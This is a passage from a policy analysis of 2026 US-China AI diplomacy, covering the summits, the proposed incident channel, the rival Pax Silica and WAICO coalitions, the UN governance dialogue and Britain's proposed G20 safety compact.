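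In the Chinese account cited by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi wanted the two countries to go further and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) concluded in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

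The trade terms were much more specific. The two sides agreed on lower tariffs for $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The Chinese list also includes an extension of the results of earlier talks in Kuala Lumpur, which were the basis of the late-2025 trade truce. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

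### Shenzhen, November 19

In a speech on November 10, Bessent raised expectations for Shenzhen by saying that the two governments would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. The exchange on testing is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander recommend.

The published Chinese account doesn't mention testing. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua does not report that Trump agreed. The only agreement it describes is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

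The American account comes from remarks to the press. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but Trump gave no details. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation.

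The next day Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI that appears in no written statement from either government. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In another, "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first could cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to begin a campaign. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving every strike or approving a plan once. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covered only nuclear weapons, but it was much clearer about what humans must decide.

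On trade, Bessent described a "robust discussion" but gave no specific results. American officials had said beforehand that they would not announce a Board of Trade agreement, so the $30 billion of tariff cuts remained unfinished. BigGo Finance reported that the presidents had agreed to maintain the truce, which it said expires in January 2027. A Reuters report on AsiaOne instead suggests that the truce's future will be decided in Miami. Six days after Shenzhen, Washington proposed its additional tariffs, which would also apply to China.

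### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

On September 24, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

It is unclear whether a second session took place in November. According to the Korea Times, the November date probably referred to the Shenzhen summit itself. If so, the governments could treat a short conversation between presidents as the promised exchange, which would be a poor substitute for a meeting of people who test models.

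There is even less evidence that the channel is working. Two days before Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Since then, neither government appears to have announced that it is operating.

| Promise | Where it appears | What has happened since |
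|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' written accounts, September | One session in September; a November session is unconfirmed |
| Incident channel | Both governments' written accounts, September | No public sign that it is operating |
| Sharing of testing practice | Bessent's speech, November 10 | No result announced |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's account of Shenzhen | No content announced |
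| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November 20 | No written version |

An incident channel needs an agreed threshold for reporting as well as a phone line. Suppose a Chinese company finds that criminals are using its open-weight model to break into hospital networks in several countries. The company would have to tell Beijing, and officials there would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to tell Washington. An early warning could help American hospitals, but it would also reveal a weakness in a Chinese product to a rival. Without an agreed threshold, both governments have a reason to wait, and the channel would be least reliable for incidents that embarrass the country reporting them. It could still be useful when one side sees an attack and wants to ask whether the other is behind it.

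### Did the trade truce make AI talks possible?

The truce probably made the AI talks easier to arrange. The first session was part of a round of trade consultations, and Bessent, who led the consultations for the United States, also made the incident proposal. The summits gave officials deadlines and gave both presidents a reason to want a few cooperative announcements.

But such talks can happen without a truce. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, when American tariffs and chip controls were in force and there was no comparable truce.

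China also had its own reasons to keep talking. CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing wanted to extend the truce, buy time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue is an easy way to keep a relationship stable, and a government can agree to one without much interest in AI safety.

Beijing did not manage to prevent the export controls. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The meeting went ahead anyway, with hand-holding and a brief hug (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. So AI talks can survive a dispute over chips, at least in the short run, perhaps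 because the talks have required so little of either side. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new controls and the unfinished tariff deal to test the truce.

Chip sales may also be a weaker bargaining tool than they seem. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese buyers had ordered few because they were trying to build their own supply. If that is right, Washington has little to gain by offering more H200s. Better chips or easier access to rented computing power would probably interest Beijing more, but the November rules restrict both.

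The case that trade crowded out AI rests partly on the written results. The May fact sheet gives a number for aircraft, a value for farm goods and a list of metals, but does not mention AI. In September, AI was one of eight items on the Chinese list. Trade officials also ran the dialogue, rather than the technical experts MacCarthy and Schonander recommend.

However, unequal detail doesn't prove that trade displaced a better AI agreement. When Trump refused more guardrails in September, he said he wanted to keep the American lead, which would be a reason to refuse even without trade talks. A simpler explanation fits the evidence, that the truce helped start the dialogue and American reluctance kept it modest. Linking the AI talks to trade may do more harm later, because if the truce lapses in January, the talks could lose both their venue and the officials who run them.

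### How far do stated positions predict commitments?

The two governments' public statements on AI governance are very different. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", Xinhua (2026) reported. Xi has repeatedly asked for human control of AI, while Trump rejects global regulation of it.

American rhetoric did not predict the small steps well. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that in early September Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Less than two weeks later, he proposed the incident channel. The two are consistent, since someone who believes in the race can also want a way to prevent accidents during it. Trump's position has predicted the outcome on larger steps well, since no written text from the three summits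 restricts what any company may build.

The summits reveal less about Xi's intentions than about Trump's. A bilateral agreement can contain only what the more reluctant side accepts, so the September texts mainly show how far Trump would go. China could ask for strict rules at little risk, knowing that Washington would refuse. It may also have more to gain from strict rules because it has less computing power. Xi may well be sincere, but a better test would be a step China could take alone, such as publishing the threshold at which it will report an incident or letting foreign experts examine how it tests its models.

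### Would allies have strengthened the American hand?

Some people argue that Washington would have got more from Beijing if it had not strained its alliances first. The argument is strongest where US leverage depends on other countries, as it does in the chip supply chain, which relies on Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies. The US tariffs apply to all three economies. The November chip rules also apply to data centres abroad, and Washington can enforce them much more easily if the host governments help.

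Rare earths are a more direct example. In May, China promised to address American shortages, but four months later the White House was still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels". If the United States had other suppliers, it would have less to ask of China, but new mines and refineries take years to build, and most would be in partner countries. American efforts to build a supply-chain coalition, including the November 2026 accord, came too late to change the 2026 talks.

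According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington sought the AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai on July 17. This explanation is doubtful because the plan for the talks grew out of the May summit, before China formed those partnerships. The commentators also have an interest in presenting the talks as a sign of American weakness.

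There is little evidence that its allies' unhappiness led Washington to make any concession on AI. It tightened chip controls before the Shenzhen summit and accepted no limits on its own companies. It offered tariff cuts, but China offered cuts on an equal value of goods, and the Supreme Court's February ruling had already weakened Trump's tariff threats. The alliance argument may be right about what the United States could have gained, but at these summits the effect of the allies' unhappiness can't be separated from the effect of the ruling.

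There is also a good case for leaving allies out. The incident channel went from an American proposal to a public commitment by both sides in less than a week. Consulting the G7 or the EU first would almost certainly have taken longer, and two governments can warn each other without anyone's permission. But negotiators saved time partly by postponing the difficult details, such as who answers and what counts as an incident. A limit on training would also be harder to agree on quickly, because other countries would have to help enforce it.

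For partners, absence carried risks beyond AI. In May the White House said that both presidents shared the goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. In September it did not elaborate on their discussion of North Korea, and the South Korean news agency Yonhap noted questions about whether they had reaffirmed the goal. Before the Washington summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, urged Trump to make clear that arms sales to Taiwan were not a bargaining chip. Xinhua then reported from Shenzhen that Trump said the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Some partners also dealt with Beijing themselves. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, held talks with Xi in November.

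On AI, the clearest disadvantage for allies is that the incident channel connects only the United States and China. If China warned the United States about a dangerous model, South Korea or Britain would hear about it only if one of the two passed the warning on. The United States could fix this by promising to share alerts with its allies, and it would need to reopen the agreement with China only if the two had agreed to keep alerts confidential.

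## Two rival coalitions, Pax Silica and WAICO

While their presidents were meeting, the United States and China were each recruiting other countries into rival coalitions. The American one, Pax Silica, began as a nonbinding declaration about supply chains, which 23 countries and the EU had signed by late June 2026. The Chinese one, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is a treaty organization based in Shanghai with 38 founding members. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both. Neither coalition appears to have made any rules on AI safety so far.

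### Three American-led texts

Three documents go under the name Pax Silica, and it is easy to confuse them. They have different signatories and cover different things.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 24 by late June 2026, 25 by August | Supply chains for AI |
| AI Opportunity statement | June 2026 | 35 | Light regulation, investment and joint exports |
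| San Francisco Declaration | November 15, 2026 | 10 | Protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure |

The coalition's founding text is the Pax Silica Declaration. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American technology think tank ITIF, lists the first seven signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. They agreed to work together on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. They want to depend less on suppliers that could cut them off, most obviously China, which has a near-monopoly on several critical minerals and has used it in the tariff war.

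Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026, and Finland, Norway, the Philippines and Sweden followed before a second summit in Washington in late June. Tanner and colleagues record that ten more members signed there, bringing the total to 24: the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) named 21 members on the summit's first day, the same list without Chile, El Salvador and Panama. ITIF counted 25 by August.

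Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement and isn't in the count. Canada, France and Italy, all G7 members, had not signed individually by June, although the EU had signed.

At the same summit, 35 governments signed the AI Opportunity statement. In the short text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories favour a "pro-growth regulatory environment", plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and say they will look for ways to export "our AI stack" together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to growth over strict regulation of AI. Countries can sign it without joining the coalition, as Bahrain did, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. At least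 ten other signatories must also have been outside the coalition, since it had only 24 members.

The San Francisco Declaration was signed in November, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Reports differ on how many governments signed it. The Financial Times counted nine, and EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) repeated that figure. The State Department's release, which Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarizes, lists ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The extra country is Singapore, which is not among those that InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) took from the Financial Times. Ten is the better number because the State Department convened the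 signing.

Those ten are the seven original members plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, and they signed at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat", so the small number doesn't show that the other members refused. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days. They may have taken longer, since *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still reported ten signatories on November 24. Some EU governments had worried that Washington's rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), on the Chinese news site Guancha.

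The San Francisco text goes further than the founding declaration. It defines two types of assets that the signatories want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and know-how that would give a hostile buyer a military, intelligence or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, power grids, communications and logistics platforms. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of their national rules on both, and propose five working groups on policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security.

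As Guancha notes, Pax Silica's members have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding export limits towards China. The accord would start to have an effect with a common list. Suppose Japan and South Korea both make a component that Chinese chipmakers need. If only Japan restricts it, the chipmakers can buy it from South Korea, but if both countries do, they have to find a third source or make it themselves. Even with a common list, each government would have to write the restriction into its own law, and could decline to do so.

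### Benefits and money

In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Helberg divided the work of Pax Silica into membership, policy and projects. Membership has grown fastest, and the projects have produced much less.

On March 26 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. $250 million would buy about 8,000 H100-equivalents at the chip price used in the draft treaty, or roughly 0.05% of the world's AI computing capacity. The fund is meant for mines and factories, but $250 million would be a small sum there too unless it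 attracts much larger private investment.

The most concrete project is the "Silicon Highway", a customs platform that would begin in Panama. Shippers of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals would attach cryptographic proof of where their cargo came from, software would estimate the risk of each shipment, and qualifying cargo would clear customs faster. If the pilot works, other Pax Silica countries could join. The State Department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the official grant listing put the programme's total funding at $0. As of November 17, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

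Faster customs would be a real advantage of Pax Silica membership, and Washington could withhold it from outsiders. Other benefits are weaker. Members get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. But foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia that assemble America's AI export packages, which makes the offer less attractive to countries with their own chip industries to promote, such as South Korea or the Netherlands.

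### A treaty organization in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing, but WAICO is not part of the UN.

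WAICO's first members included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The Asian members included Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By August 19, WAICO had 38 members.

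Signing a treaty usually signals that a government intends to join, and ratifying it means that the country agrees to be bound. China's legislature voted to ratify on November 6, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported, making China the first member to do so. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, still gave the number of founding members as 38 and spoke of getting the organization running (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). So in November governments were still setting up WAICO, and they were much less committed to it than the word "treaty" suggests.

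WAICO members mainly get access and training. Guo promised practical cooperation and capacity-building for the global South, and many governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue. Members' obligations are less clear, because the foreign ministry's summary of the agreement mentions no dues, voting rules or power to bind members. Those details will determine whether China can steer the organization alone or has to win votes.

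A weakness of WAICO as a club is that countries can get much of what China offers without joining. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model. Emily Weinstein of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, says that China often supplies the infrastructure to run such models too, free or at a much lower cost than competitors. That could make countries dependent on Chinese technology even if they never join WAICO. By contrast, Washington can withhold American chips by requiring a licence and refusing to grant it.

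### Kazakhstan and the draft letter

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the June summit in Washington. American officials presented the country as the first member from Central Asia and an important source of critical minerals. Three weeks later Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and minister for AI, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Between the two signings, Kazakhstan also joined the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of national leaders, UN officials and company executives convened with the UN's telecommunications agency.

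Kazakhstan looks like a textbook case of hedging. It has minerals that the United States wants, and it borders China. It could hope for American investment in its mines and for Chinese AI models and training, and nothing it had signed in Washington was legally binding.

On August 17, Reuters reported on an undated State Department draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft reads, according to the version of the story carried by TechCentral. The letter describes the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that a country cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. The draft doesn't name China, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways", and that countries that also joined Beijing's framework would lose their place in the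 American one.

It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter. Reuters could not determine when officials meant to send it or whether they might still change it, and two days later *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) still said Washington was drafting it. The department would not comment on leaked documents, and Kazakhstan's embassy did not respond to Reuters. The Chinese embassy in Washington said politicizing trade and technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

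The membership figures provide a little indirect evidence. WAICO gained nine members in the month before the leak and, by China's own count, none in the almost three months after it. The leak may have scared off other candidates, or the countries that wanted to be founders may have already signed. The figures can't show whether Kazakhstan had second thoughts, because a founding member that loses interest may still be counted.

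By the logic of Nordhaus's climate clubs, the threat of expulsion from Pax Silica would work only if a country lost more by being expelled than it gained from WAICO. A country expelled in August 2026 would have lost some investment opportunities, help with purchases and a possible place in a customs scheme that did not exist yet. Kazakhstan might value good relations with a large neighbour more than these benefits. Expulsion would also hurt the United States, which recruited Kazakhstan for its minerals. The threat would be much stronger if Washington tied chip licences to it, but the parts of the letter quoted by Reuters do not mention them.

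The letter may have been meant more for countries still deciding whether to join WAICO than for Kazakhstan. Of the 35 addressees, Reuters knew of only one that had joined both coalitions. An early warning could be enough to keep the others out of WAICO, since a government that has not joined loses little by staying out.

### How many countries have taken a side?

The table uses the 24 Pax Silica signatories known by name from June, WAICO's 38 members and the UN's 193 members. The EU's signature complicates the count because only five of its 27 countries also signed for themselves. The right-hand column counts all 27 as Pax Silica members and is based on the assumption that none of them has joined WAICO.

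| Membership | Countries that signed themselves | With all EU countries counted in Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica only | 22 | 44 |
| WAICO only | 37 | 37 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 133 | 111 |

On either count, most countries belong to neither coalition, which is the simplest objection to the idea that AI has already divided the world in two.

Among the countries that have joined a coalition, though, the division is fairly sharp. Only one has joined both, whereas four or five would have done so by chance if governments had joined each coalition without regard to the other. The draft letter can't explain this, because nearly all of these countries signed before it leaked. Older alignments probably explain it, since Japan and Australia were never likely to join a Chinese-led body, nor Russia and Iran an American-led one.

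Counting countries also gives Togo the same weight as Germany. Pax Silica includes the United States, the EU, Japan and India, and WAICO includes China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, so together they cover most of the world's largest economies. But neither includes both the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a cap on training.

A bipolar split involves separate technology and standards as well as separate institutions. Gloria Shkurti Özdemir argues in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (2026) that countries won't choose sides, because the two coalitions recruit "from different levels of the same supply chain". On this view, Pax Silica is mostly for countries that make, finance or supply the hardware, while WAICO is for those that want to use AI and have a say in its rules, so a country could need both. The argument fits the founders well, since nearly every company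 with a strong hold on chipmaking is based in a Pax Silica country or Taiwan. It fits Kazakhstan even better, but the Philippines and El Salvador less well, and it doesn't explain why so few countries have acted on it.

Pax Silica's members also disagree among themselves. Helberg has called digital sovereignty, in the sense of building AI infrastructure at home, "backward and counterproductive", while the EU promotes it. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that the Emirates wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". Beijing also built a July position paper for the UN around respect for digital sovereignty. Stanciuc reports that it affirms every country's right to choose its own path in digital technology. The EU's and China's policies differ, since the EU mainly wants more control over its suppliers, while China also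 wants other governments to stay out of how it runs its internet. But the EU and Emirati positions show that joining Pax Silica has not brought governments round to Washington's view of technology.

### Rules on safety, or supply and training?

Neither coalition has adopted a rule that would change what a leading developer builds or releases.

On the American side this seems to be deliberate. The AI Opportunity statement does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Helberg, quoted in New India Abroad, said that Pax Silica believes in "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and that the United States would resist "burdensome regulations" that reach across borders. The San Francisco Declaration covers security, but only in the sense of protection against theft, sabotage and hostile control, so a government could fully comply with it while its companies released a dangerous model.

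That creates a problem for the allies-first route to common rules. Pax Silica has most of the necessary members, including the Netherlands and South Korea, and it is slowly building the means of control. But its leading member is using it to argue for fewer rules, so members that want to work on safety do so elsewhere. On November 10, for instance, the Dutch government published *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which stresses that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

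WAICO's objectives include safe and ethical AI as well as wider access to AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states. In 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said the organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reported. By November 2026 the ministry was emphasizing capacity-building instead.

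WAICO's guidelines could still work in practice. If 38 countries used the same test before a hospital or ministry bought an AI system, Chinese companies and other suppliers would have a good reason to pass it. Limiting what developers build would be harder. WAICO's host insists on each country's right to choose its own path in technology, so the organization would find it hard to tell any member, especially the host, to stop training a model.

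### Do coalitions bring order or harden the split?

One argument for coalitions is that no government can secure the chip supply chain alone. Helberg points out that the know-how to design a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. A control that only one country applies is also easy to get around. Mines, refineries and chip plants take years to pay off, so investors want to know that friendly governments will still be buying when these sites open. A group of 24 can coordinate faster than the UN's 193 members, and can do so without China, whose hold on minerals is the reason for the effort. In its launch statement, reported by The Tribune, the State Department called Pax Silica a "positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others".

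China makes a different case for its coalition, WAICO. The state newspaper Economic Daily argues in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) that AI governance is badly fragmented and gives developing countries far too little representation. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents WAICO as an answer to the global South's call to close the digital divide. Any willing government may join. When asked about the San Francisco accord, China's foreign ministry warned against drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive circles.

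Each government has undercut its own account of its coalition. The US claim that Pax Silica isolates no one is hard to reconcile with a draft letter that would expel members for joining something else. China promises to share AI, but Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models. If it did, WAICO's members might lose the access they had joined to get. China's complaint about representation is fair, but it doesn't follow that a Chinese-led organization in Shanghai would give WAICO's members more influence than the UN does.

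The case against coalitions is that they can turn a rivalry between two governments into a division among sixty. Countries that must choose one side may stop sharing test results and incident reports with the other, even where sharing would do them no harm. Following two sets of guidelines would be expensive for companies in small countries. The United States and China also each have something the other needs, which gives both a reason to keep talking. Separating their supply chains would remove that reason, so more secure supply for Pax Silica's members could make the relationship with China less stable.

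Neither effect has had much time to appear. Pax Silica had no confirmed spending by November, and WAICO was barely operating. A ban on joining both would harden the split most. Without such a ban, the two coalitions could coexist much as overlapping trade agreements do, and members of both could carry technical standards from one to the other. Kazakhstan is too small to do much of that alone. India or Indonesia could do more, but each has joined only one coalition.

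Washington's trade policy also complicates the case for secure supply. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* argues that the coalition is "in a tough place" without predictable trade. Investments in chips, minerals and undersea cables typically take five to ten years, longer than the Trump administration will last, and companies won't commit to them if a tariff might wipe out their revenue. Ten days after the San Francisco signing, the US Trade Representative proposed additional tariffs on at least four of the nine partners that had signed, namely India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

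## Attempts to proceed without the two powers

Most countries belong to neither coalition, and some governments don't want to wait for the United States and China to agree on AI rules. The UN has held worldwide talks, Britain wants the G20 to adopt a safety compact in 2027, and researchers have proposed that middle powers pool their technology and purchasing power. These efforts could produce shared evidence, common standards and rules for the participants' own markets, but they could not limit what American and Chinese companies train.

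Only a middle-power coalition would leave out both powers. The United States and China both belong to the UN and the G20, and either country can weaken their agreements.

### The UN dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN's work is based on a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on August 26, 2025. The resolution set up a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and excluded military AI from both.

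The panel's experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. Each year they summarize existing research in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger and the evidence for it but can't tell governments which law to pass. The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary of each session. The UN has to support both from existing resources and voluntary donations.

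The United States opposes both the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its AI panel. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that American officials spoke against UN involvement the day before the Dialogue's launch in September 2025. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The UN record shows 117 votes in favour and 2 against, with only Paraguay joining the United States. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that month that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. The United States could not stop the UN from creating the panel, but it can still decline to help it.

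The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026. It drew delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

China was much friendlier than the United States, which sent only working-level officials. In a speech reported in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), Ambassador Jia Guide presented the UN as the main channel for AI governance and stressed capacity-building and digital sovereignty. Beijing had already urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. This position is popular with developing countries and places no obligations on Chinese developers.

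Governments had ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups had ranked safety first. The difference is understandable, since a ministry without computing power or trained staff can do little with a safety standard, and researchers and campaigners worry more about what the models might do. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, asked in its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for financing and measurable progress.

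The co-chairs' summary is closer to the governments' ranking. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI has great promise, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
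- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the four themes on the UN programme, but none of these four points concerns testing or limiting frontier models.

The session could not adopt a binding rule, approve a technical standard or allocate money. It produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives and let smaller groups of countries go ahead on particular problems. Chatham House suggests that some could pool computing power, while others agree on methods for marking AI-generated images or detecting deepfakes. It also warns that the approach could add to fragmentation if governments handle it badly.

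The next session, in New York in May 2027, has a somewhat stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. If governments voted as they did in February, opponents of the two bodies would lose. But both bodies depend on spare resources and donations, so they could shrink even without a vote against them.

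### Britain's Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

1. AI systems follow human intentions, and people can notice failures and intervene.
2. Developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
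3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI benefits the public, and criminals and other bad actors can't get hold of it.

Reporting and independent checks could become rules fairly soon, because an outsider can see whether a company has filed a report or let in an evaluator. Human control is much harder to turn into a rule. Burnham's own statement warns that AI may soon improve itself in ways that nobody can fully understand or guarantee to control, so a government could promise human control without knowing how to achieve it.

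Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by Politico, says that Britain will first seek consensus on technical standards. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who as prime minister brought the G20 together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. But that crisis had already cost those governments a great deal of money, while Burnham is asking them to act before a disaster happens.

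The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the compact. The group has also just endorsed a very different text, G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), an American initiative centred on productivity and growth that members backed in North Carolina on September 2. Its objectives are voluntary. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that every member supported it, including China and Russia. According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), members favoured using existing regulators over creating new ones for AI, but still disagreed about oversight and safety.

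The two compacts could be compatible if Britain asks for little. Prompt incident reports and outside testing don't need a new regulator, and American developers already let a US government centre evaluate their models under voluntary agreements. The United States might therefore support a voluntary British compact, but almost certainly not a binding one. Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI* reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI at the November 2025 G20 summit, which Trump boycotted. Ten months later the G20 adopted the American text.

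Britain's claim to neutrality is also doubtful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham was presenting the country as an honest broker. The same week, according to Stan (2026) in *'Rise to this moment'*, he told the UN about an AI defence partnership with the United States. Chatham House counts Britain's membership of Pax Silica among its advantages, along with its contacts in both Washington and Beijing. Membership may help with Washington and other members, but Beijing has less reason to see a signatory of the San Francisco Declaration as impartial.

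If consensus fails, Britain could still invite willing countries to sign without the others. It would have more to offer them if it had rules of its own. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. This avoids a law that later clashes with the agreement, but Washington's refusal could then delay British rules as well as international ones. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommends that Britain help other middle powers cooperate, which would not require American or Chinese consent.

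### Pooling technology and public purchasing

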